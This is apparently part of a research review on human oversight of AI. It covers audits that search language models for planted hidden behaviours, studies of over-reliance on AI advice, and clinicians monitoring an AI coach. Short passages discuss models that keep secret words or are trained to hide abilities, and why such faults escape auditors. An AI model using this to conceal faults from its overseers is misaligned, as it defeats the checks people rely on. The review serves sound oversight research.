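A team that finds planted faults reliably, without raising many false alarms, has shown that it can find faults of that kind with the tools and access it had. This is much stronger evidence than a statement that the tools seemed helpful. But the result belongs to the combination of people and tools. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although everyone had the same screen and the same agent. (Those groups had only six and seven people.)

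The number of different faults matters as well as the number of searchers. Four teams looking for the same hidden objective provide four observations of how people search, but only one of how hard such objectives are to find. The billing and timetable defects differed widely in how hard they were to find, even though the same researchers designed both for the same kind of task.

An organization usually wants to know what it means when auditors search a real model and find nothing. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has a serious fault. In trials, its auditors detected 80% of planted faults and raised false alarms on 10% of sound models. If they now report no fault, the probability that there is one falls to

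(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.09.

This reassuring result assumes that the auditors would detect natural faults as often as planted ones. If they would detect just 30% of natural faults, the probability falls only to 25%, and the bank has learned very little from the audit. A test that uses only planted faults cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

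Researchers usually plant a behaviour in a finished language model by training it further on examples or descriptions of that behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes the behaviour unrealistically easy to find. They made 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often.

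They then measured how well four interpretability techniques revealed the quirks. The results varied greatly between models that behaved almost identically. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into part of the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards. Working them into the original training is probably closer to how a natural fault arises. They were also often harder to find when a model had learned them from another model's outputs.

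The experiment shows that how a fault is planted can substantially change a tool's score, so success with one method is weak evidence about faults that arise in other ways. It does not estimate how many natural faults human auditors would miss, because it used language models instead of people to interpret and score the results, and its models were much smaller than those in commercial use.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest one reason for the difference. When a model has learned to keep a secret word, for example, that word may show up in its internal activity even though it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can find it by looking for anything out of place. The natural mistakes they studied had causes that were already in the prompt, such as the misleading parameter names that confused Gemma. If a tool reveals the concept "maximum" when the prompt contains the word "max",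 the auditor has no reason to find it odd.

This may explain why the tools helped in earlier auditing games but did not help predict natural behaviour. But the tasks also differed: searchers in the auditing games had to discover an unknown behaviour, while the later task was to predict the effect of an edit. A fair comparison would use the same task for planted and natural faults.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that models trained directly to hide abilities may be harder to catch than models that develop the same problem by accident. Dissanayake and colleagues chose silent defects that would pass the automatic check, while some of a coding agent's ordinary mistakes would fail it. A low detection rate for planted faults therefore does not prove that people would do as badly with natural ones.

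Researchers can rely less on any one kind of fault by planting many kinds in several ways and reporting the results separately. They can also reuse natural faults whose causes are already known. If engineers once discovered that the bank's model misread incomes in foreign currencies, the bank could give the old version to auditors who had not heard about the problem. Such a test would be realistic, but it can include only faults that somebody has already found, and those may be easier to detect than the ones still hidden.

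## Decisions and checks made with AI help

Findings about people who had to attend to a model's explanation may not hold for people who can ignore it. An auditor looking for a planted fault has a reason to doubt the model, while a loan officer with a queue of applicants mainly wants to settle each case and can choose whether to study the explanation.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran the same nutrition exercise in two forms. In both, people saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was right 75% of the time. In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide, a version of forward simulation. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves; 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an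 explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI.

One kind of explanation showed four photographs of meals that the AI had classed as similar. The other listed the ingredients the AI had recognized. Everyone who saw explanations used both kinds, one in each half of the session.

Among the people predicting the AI's answers, 58% trusted the version with photographs more and 62% preferred it. Among those making decisions, 65% trusted the ingredient lists more and 63% preferred them. Yet when the AI's recommendation was wrong, the people making decisions gave the right answer more often with photographs (63% of the time) than with ingredient lists (48%). When the recommendation was right, they did about equally well with either kind (78% and 81%).

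Buçinca and colleagues think the reversal comes from mental effort. People predicting the AI's output must work through its explanation, so they like the easier kind. People deciding about food can glance at a list of ingredients, take it as a sign of competence, and accept the recommendation. In a follow-up, 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them attend more closely, and eight of them preferred the photographs. That fits the theory, but the 11 were mostly graduate students and may have differed from the online participants in other ways. The two online experiments also differed in pay and slightly in the wording of the explanations. The main results held up when the researchers repeated both experiments.

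Neither group did better than a simple rule would have. People correctly predicted the AI's answer 64% of the time, but they could have scored 75% by repeating the true answer, which was on the screen. In the decision task, people scored 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendation and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 75%. The rise from 68% to 74% doesn't show that explanations improved anyone's judgement of food, because the explanations could have raised scores just by making people accept the AI's recommendations more often.

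### Over-reliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines over-reliance as the percentage of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts. Under-reliance is rejecting the AI's right answers. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often either happens, so researchers have to calculate accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

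Suppose the bank's model is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and an officer judges the same applicants with and without it.

| | Model right (80 cases) | Model wrong (20 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Officer with the model | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Model alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The model has made the officer more accurate, so a before-and-after comparison looks good. But the officer now corrects only 4 of the model's errors and overturns 4 of its correct recommendations, so the bank would make as many correct decisions with the model alone. If the bank employs the officer to catch the model's errors, the model's help has made things worse.

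The officer accepts 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 80%. The advice didn't cause all of these errors, since the officer got 10 of those cases wrong when working alone.

### Opportunity and risk

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of analysis to people who check the work of AI systems. Raters judged, for example, whether an assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and whether statements about various cultures were true. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Each item received nine judgements, three from people working alone and three from people using each of two kinds of AI help. The most common answer in each set of three counted as the human answer. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's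 Gemini 3 Flash, also answered every item on their own.

Shi and colleagues define the opportunity, Ω, as the share of items on which the human answer is right and the AI's is wrong. The risk, R, is the share on which the human answer is wrong and the AI's is right. For Sonnet and people working alone, Ω was 12.7% and R was 15.5%. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, so both were right on 49.8% and both were wrong on 22.0%.

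| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Replacing all of Sonnet's answers with human ones would gain the opportunity and lose the risk:

65.3 + 12.7 − 15.5 = 62.5%.

A perfect selector, which always chose the right answer when either side had it, would gain the opportunity and lose nothing:

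65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

Complementarity means that a combination of people and AI does better than either alone. Selecting between their answers can improve on the better of the two by at most the smaller of Ω and R. If the AI is better, Ω is smaller than R, and replacing some of the AI's answers with people's can add at most Ω. If people are better, the limit is R. Here the limit is 12.7 percentage points.

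That limit depends on how often Sonnet and people are wrong on the same items. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on 13.0% of items (0.347 × 0.375). Both were actually wrong on 22.0%, which reduced the opportunity from 21.7% to 12.7%. People were still a better partner for Sonnet than Gemini was. On the items that Shi and colleagues reserved for testing, perfect selection between Sonnet and people would have scored 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for Sonnet and Gemini.

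A large opportunity doesn't prove that people know something the AI doesn't. On yes/no items, a coin toss would be right on about half of the AI's errors, and a perfect selector would use all of those correct answers. The pattern of disagreements is more informative. On one group of robot tasks, people and Sonnet disagreed 66 times, and people were right 49 times. Most of those 49 were unsafe tasks that people refused and Sonnet accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted, so part of their success came from a general readiness to refuse.

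A perfect selector would need to know the right answers, so any real one will make some mistakes. It improves on the AI's accuracy only if the AI errors it fixes outnumber the correct answers it replaces. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, model, type of help and measure of the AI's confidence. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. One difficulty is that low AI confidence does not reliably mark the items on which people do better. When Sonnet's repeated answers to a question varied and people disagreed with it, people were right more often than Sonnet about cultural facts but less often about reasoning puzzles.

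### How help changed people's errors

One kind of help showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without any indication of which one Sonnet ranked highest. In the other kind, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

| Human answers | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
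|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| With Sonnet's candidates | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

With Sonnet's candidates, people's overall accuracy barely changed, but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. They gained about as much by agreeing with Sonnet when it was right as they lost by agreeing when it was wrong. The share of items that people got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have scored about 72% instead of 78%. An organization that monitored only its raters' overall accuracy would have seen almost no change.

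Raters often missed the correct answer even when it was on the screen. In the dataset about deception, when Sonnet had ranked the correct candidate below a wrong one, raters who chose a candidate chose the correct one only 11% of the time. They could not see the ranking, so they may have found the rationale for the wrong answer more persuasive. In one case, an assistant told a user that people of the user's demographic were less likely to have an eating disorder, which presumed that the user was male, and then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three people working alone called this deceptive, in line with the dataset's label, but two of the three who saw Sonnet's candidates called it honest.

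Gemini's smaller questions sometimes failed in a different way. In one item, raters had to identify a Danish film director from a chain of birth years. Gemini's own final answer was right, but raters saw only the intermediate questions. Each of the three started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and they ended up with three different wrong names. (Only one of the three people working alone found the right name.)

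This comparison was not randomised. Shi and colleagues collected the three sets of answers in separate studies, and their records do not show that participants were assigned to them at random. All the unassisted answers about robot tasks came from only 11 people, so a few unusually careful raters could have affected that result. Still, a less able group would probably have done worse whether the AI was right or wrong, whereas the assisted groups did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if the help pulled their answers towards the AI's.

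The "AI wrong" column is also based on the answers the models gave on their own, which sometimes differed from the advice raters saw. On two factual datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped raters. Human accuracy on one of those datasets fell by 26 points with Sonnet's candidates, and poor advice may account for much of that drop.

Shi and colleagues corrected two data-handling errors that would have changed their final results. On one dataset, answers from an earlier stage of the project were mistakenly included in the unassisted group, giving it about seven answers per question instead of three. A vote among seven people is more reliable than a vote among three, so the help looked more harmful than it was. On another dataset, the software discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because of their formatting, which made Gemini's help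 look better.

### Explanations for two kinds of puzzle

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to different kinds of help. In one experiment, 100 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a three-by-three grid from eight options. In another, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. Each group had 20 people, and each person answered ten questions. The AI's suggestion was right on six of the ten, so someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 60%.

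| Task | Help in addition to the AI's answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
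| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The paper's first version concludes that fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on the AI without reliably making them more accurate. The visual puzzle results seem to support this, since people who saw explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probability the AI gave to each option. But the LSAT results suggest the opposite. People who saw language model explanations did best both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and were the only group to outperform the AI.

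The evidence from the visual puzzles is also weaker than it looks, because the two rates come from 13 of 80 and 30 of 80 correct answers on only four different puzzles. The paper reports the same test statistic for these corrections as for overall accuracy, as it also does for the LSAT results, so it is unclear whether the researchers tested the corrections separately. The test on the visual puzzles compared more groups than the table shows. For overall accuracy, these included the group without AI, whose score of only 24.6% could have made the result significant by itself.

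A revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, draws a more cautious conclusion. It reports no significant difference between the kinds of help on the visual puzzles and recommends different strategies for different tasks. The data support this conclusion better, although groups of 20 are too small to show that the kinds of help were equally good.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit problems already stated in words, while for a visual puzzle the reader has to translate the sentences into shapes. The AI's probabilities were also more useful on the visual puzzles, where they tracked its accuracy more closely. On the LSAT, the AI usually gave its chosen answer a very high probability even when it was wrong, so the probabilities were a poor warning of errors.

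A smaller experiment separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. After they saw the AI's answer, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while average confidence stayed about the same (3.66 and 3.61 out of 5). The explanation then raised confidence to 3.81 without improving accuracy, which was 48.8%.

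*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and did not meaningfully improve average accuracy. People who read persuasive explanations took longer to decide, and fewer of them outperformed the AI, so extra time spent on an explanation is not good evidence that someone is checking it.

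### Willingness to say "I don't know"

A loan officer who is unsure can ask for more documents instead of approving or refusing. Experiments that require an answer to every question cannot show whether AI advice makes people less likely to withhold judgement in this way. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured this effect in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let people decline any of them. They chose details that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

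Across the experiments, people declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions without AI, and between 1% and 8% with AI advice. The effect was about the same size whether the advice appeared automatically or people had to request it.

With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2% right. The second group attempted more questions, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people without AI averaged 29.6 out of 100 when no money was at stake, and people with AI averaged 75.9. A manager who chose to check the less confident group's answers would therefore have checked the group that was right more often.

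In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. These payments made people with AI more accurate, and in two of the three experiments also made them more willing to decline. When participants could choose whether to see the advice, the payments made them request it less often. People with AI still did badly, though. In one experiment, those with money at stake got 16% of the questions right, declined 8%, and got 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent per question, and declining every question would have cost nothing.

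Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the AI, and someone who had had good experiences with chatbots could reasonably expect a correct answer about a well-known film. The experiments show that people failed to recognize bad advice on this subject and that having the advice removed most of their caution. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a reliable AI, so the experiments do not show that people would be better off declining as often with an AI that was usually right.

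### When explanations make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a more hopeful account of over-reliance, in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, people have no reason to check. If the explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task, they should use it and catch more errors.

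The experiments used mazes in which participants had to say which of four exits was connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its suggestion was right in 80% of the mazes. Half of the 340 people in the first experiment saw only the suggestion. The other half also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

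The highlighted path made no detectable difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could solve easily without it. It also made no detectable difference in 25-by-25 mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted one. In 50-by-50 mazes, where finding the route alone was hard, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. In later experiments, over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money and when the explanation was easier to follow. A highlighted path, for example, takes less work to check than a written list of turns.

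These results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but the mazes were an unusually favourable case. Every wrong suggestion came with a visible error that took no expertise to spot. A heatmap of a loan application may show that income counted heavily against the applicant, but the loan officer cannot tell from it whether the recommendation is right. A copy of the payslip beside the income figure would be more like the highlighted path, because the officer could compare the two in seconds. The path also does not show how the AI works, since it would be just as useful if the AI had found the exit by some other method.

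*Human-AI Complementarity*, by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), found a similar contrast in fact-checking. People who saw an AI's verdict, confidence and explanation relied on it too much, while those who saw only the search results and evidence it had gathered trusted it more appropriately. This fits the effort-based account, since people can check a claim more easily when they have the evidence and can more easily skip the check when they are given a verdict. Jain and colleagues also found that using the AI's confidence to choose between its rating and a person's did better than either people or AI alone. This kind of selection brought no average gain in Shi and colleagues' study, which covered a much wider range of tasks.

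### Do people and AI do better together?

Single experiments don't show how often combining humans with AI succeeds. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and expressed each result as Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people and AI are about equally good, the second comparison slightly understates how well combinations do, because the higher of two measured scores is probably partly due to luck. It is still the more relevant comparison for a bank that can use either the officer or the model.

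Human-AI combinations outperformed both people and AI working alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by one research team that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
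| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little basis for rejecting the AI's advice. If they are right, human checking will work worst where organizations most want AI, on tasks it does better than their staff. But the tasks compared differ in many ways, so the comparison does not establish that skill made the difference.

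Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. This is compatible with the maze results, since an average can include both explanations that helped people check the AI and explanations that only persuaded them. Most of the experiments involved decisions, and in over 95% of the combinations a person made the final choice after receiving the AI's input. The average is therefore weak evidence about arrangements in which people and AI do separate parts of a job.

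In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first analysis. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. From 1,955 results in 420 papers, they again found that combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The 95% confidence interval for the second figure, −0.52 to −0.18, includes the earlier estimate of −0.23, so there is no clear sign that combinations have become worse.

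This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Such a gain could also come from people following the AI more readily, as it could in the nutrition experiment.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also reported how well the AI did alone. For the rest, readers cannot tell from the scores whether people improved on the AI's work or made it worse.

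## Studies of experts doing their own work

Most of the people in these experiments had no special knowledge of the task and little to lose if they got it wrong. A loan officer deciding real applications, by contrast, has years of experience to weigh against the model's advice. A bad loan costs the bank money, and other applicants are waiting. The officer also learns late, or never, whether a decision was right.

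Experience changes what people want from an explanation. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Adde and colleagues (2025) spent 18 months following the developers and clinicians behind a system that predicts infants' risk of cerebral palsy. The clinicians trusted the system when they could compare its predictions with their own assessments, and they did not need a detailed account of how it worked. This comparison gives them a check that doesn't depend on the system's explanation of itself, but it is weakest on the cases they would misjudge alone, where they most need help.

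### Fraud analysts at an online retailer

Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, has taken part in two experiments with professional analysts. Its model gives each order at a large online retailer a risk score. The system automatically approves orders with low scores and declines those with high ones. Analysts judge most of the rest, so they mainly see orders the model can't classify confidently.

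In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three analysts judged past orders in three stages. They saw only the order details at first, then the model's score as well, and finally an explanation too. Each explanation listed the six features that had contributed most to the score according to LIME, SHAP or a third attribution method, TreeInterpreter.

With the details alone, the analysts judged 62% of orders correctly and took 60 seconds per order. Adding the model's score cut the time to 45 seconds, but accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as chance. With explanations, accuracy was between 57% and 60%. Jesus and colleagues report this as an improvement over the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the analysts still did no better than they had without the model.

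In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, using orders the analysts had not seen before. They changed the design to make it more like the analysts' daily work.

| | 2021 experiment | 2022 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders that were fraudulent | 50% (artificially balanced) | 15% (the real rate) |
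| Choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Main measure of good decisions | Accuracy | Share of possible revenue lost |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features, irrelevant features |
| Orders per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | About the explanation only | The same in every condition |

A balanced test helps show whether people can predict a model, but here it may have penalized habits that serve analysts well at work. In 2021 the analysts approved roughly four in five orders. If half of 100 orders are fraudulent, anyone who approves 80 must approve at least 30 fraudulent ones.

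Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally costly. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that approving a fraudulent order costs the retailer three times the order's value, while declining a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value. The 0.8 combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing the customer's future business, which they valued at three times the order. A legitimate order that goes through is therefore worth four times its value, and the share of revenue lost is

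(3 × value of frauds approved + 0.8 × value of legitimate orders declined) / (4 × value of all legitimate orders).

Suppose 15 of 100 orders are fraudulent and each order is worth $100. An analyst who approves every order loses $4,500 of a possible $34,000, or 13.2%. That analyst is also right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition.

| Analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per order | Decisions correct | Frauds caught | Escalated |
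|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

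None of the explanations significantly improved revenue or accuracy compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Yet the analysts said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with genuine explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone.

The placebos help to explain this rise in confidence. Some listed features chosen at random, and others listed useless facts such as the number of cents in the price. The analysts rated the available information as worse with placebos than with the order details alone, although the same details were still on the screen. Their ratings distinguished sensible explanations from silly ones, but the analysts lost about as much revenue with the placebos as with genuine explanations.

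Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of the earlier study, which they say found a statistically significant gain from explanations. That gain was not significant, so the contrast is smaller than they suggest, and neither experiment shows a reliable benefit from explanations. The clearer reversal was in the effect of the model's score, which lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points in 2021 and raised it by 6 in 2022. Several parts of the design changed at once, so it is impossible to say which one caused the reversal.

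Most of the time saved by the score in 2022 came from fewer escalations. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that a senior analyst would take ten minutes to decide an escalated order and would always decide correctly. The score reduced escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% of orders, which under that assumption accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The saving is real if the analysts no longer needed a second opinion, but they may instead have become less cautious, like the people who gave fewer "I don't know" answers when they received AI advice about films.

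### What realism costs

Using the real fraud rate made the experiment more relevant but less precise. Each condition had more orders in 2022 than in 2021 but fewer frauds, about 75 compared with 100 or 150. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with genuine explanations. These differences could be due to chance, but the data don't rule out that explanations led analysts to miss considerably more fraud.

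Only three analysts were available, so the researchers could not give different people different conditions. Everyone went through the three stages in the same sequence, so some of the speed they gained with the score may have come from practice. Practice cannot explain why they then slowed down when they saw explanations. Assigning a condition at random to each order would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the condition. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls this design interleaved. With this design, though, analysts who had just read an explanation might look at the next order differently.

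Even the 2022 experiment differed from the analysts' normal work. The orders were old, so no money depended on the decisions, and one analyst found the work much less stressful than usual. At work, analysts also receive feedback on their mistakes, which might eventually teach them when an explanation is worth reading. In interviews, one analyst said they ignored explanations that made no sense, and another said they double-checked every explanation, which may have taken longer than it would at work.

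Experiments like this are hard to arrange. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) explain that the analysts had to take time away from their regular work. For their next project, on matching submitted papers to reviewers, their group used a substitute task. At many conferences, a senior academic called a meta-reviewer chooses reviewers for each paper from a list ranked by a model. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 271 crowdworkers rather than meta-reviewers, asking them to match a news summary to one of three articles, with up to three minutes for each question.

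Everyone saw a score for how similar each article was to the summary, and four of the five groups also saw highlights in the articles. On hard questions, where the articles covered similar events, the article with the highest score was the right answer only 33.3% of the time.

| Highlights | Correct on hard questions |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| SHAP, showing what affected the similarity score | 35.2% |
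| Key sentences chosen by a summarizing program | 36.7% |
| Sentences similar in meaning to those in the summary | 58.6% |

Most people in every group with highlights said the highlights were helpful, including the two groups that did worse than people without highlights. Chen and Talwalkar later described this as explanations making people more confident, but the published results are about perceived helpfulness, not confidence in each answer.

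SHAP may have done badly because it highlighted text that had influenced a score that was usually misleading. In one example, only the correct article mentioned rising river levels, and the SHAP highlights did not make that detail stand out. The most successful highlights marked the parts of each article that a careful reader would want to check, rather than explaining the model.

However, the substitute task probably favoured tools that matched sentences, because the researchers had added a detail from one article to the summary to make sure that only that article was correct. Choosing a reviewer rarely depends on finding one such detail. Several reviewers may be suitable, and a meta-reviewer may know some personally. The result is good evidence that people can like highlights that mislead them, but much weaker evidence about which highlights would help meta-reviewers.

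### What studies in healthcare measure

Healthcare researchers have had more success recruiting professionals. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI systems. In 75 of them, the participants included people with medical training. But the studies most often measured understanding (33 studies), usually by asking participants whether they understood, and trust (about 30). Only 23 measured how well people performed a task with the system.

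Twenty-five studies considered whether explanations contained what users expected to see (plausibility), while one measured whether they reflected the model's reasoning (faithfulness). Having experts judge plausibility may at least reveal that a model is using a medically absurd feature.

The review defines reliance as willingness to hand control to the system, and counts only two studies of it. About ten others recorded whether people changed their answers after seeing the AI's output or how often they agreed with it. These measures are closer to behavioural reliance, so the count of two understates how often researchers looked at what people did. Many results are also imprecise, since 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer participants.

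It is unclear which professionals benefit most from explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experts, but one study in Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' review found that the most experienced people benefited and the least experienced did worse with explanations.

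The experiment in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* is more like the fraud studies. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The second increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons worked through the conditions in that order, so some of the first increase may have come from practice, or from a second look if the scans were the same.

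### Clinicians reviewing an AI coach

Organizations can also learn from experts who review a system already in use. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes ten months of such reviews at Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists. Its AI coach had held 352,649 conversations with clients between therapy sessions.

The company decided against having clinicians review every reply. Waiting for approval would have made the coach much less useful between sessions, and Scult and colleagues also doubted that reviewing every reply would make clients safer. They cite research showing that even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, so reviewing its output becomes more like watching for rare events.

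One language model checks each conversation for signs of danger as it happens, and another scores every conversation for quality. Psychologists and social workers then review a selection. They prioritize safety alerts, sample low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily, and include some unflagged conversations at random.

The reviewers found two problems of a kind that searches for planted faults cannot uncover. The safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, and the coach tended to side with clients when they described conflicts with other people. The team traced part of the second problem to the coach's memory, which let it absorb the client's view over many turns, so they reduced how much of the earlier conversation it could see.

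Clinicians confirmed quality problems in flagged conversations about four times as often as in unflagged ones. This shows that the automated scores helped direct the clinicians' attention, but not how many problems the scores missed. Suppose the system flags 50 of 1,000 conversations, and clinicians would find problems in 40% of those and 10% of the rest. They would then find problems in 20 flagged conversations and 95 unflagged ones. The random sample is therefore essential for estimating how common problems are. If the clinicians knew which conversations the system had flagged, they may also have judged those more harshly.

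This is a company's account of its own product, not a controlled test. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, one advises it, and the other collaborates with it on research. The account includes no comparison group in which clinicians reviewed every reply, so it cannot show that selective review is safer. It does show that experts reading real conversations can find faults that developers can fix.

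### Testing whether experts understand AI's work

Reviewing AI output is also becoming a large part of the work of AI researchers, whose models now write most of the code at leading companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether the people responsible for such work understand it. Independent auditors would choose an experiment or a change to a system and question its contributors at short notice, as in an oral exam. Contributors could use AI to find and display material, but not to answer. For every important aspect, at least one contributor would have to explain it adequately. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem.

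Auditors could detect a widespread loss of understanding by checking a random sample of contributions. If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance.

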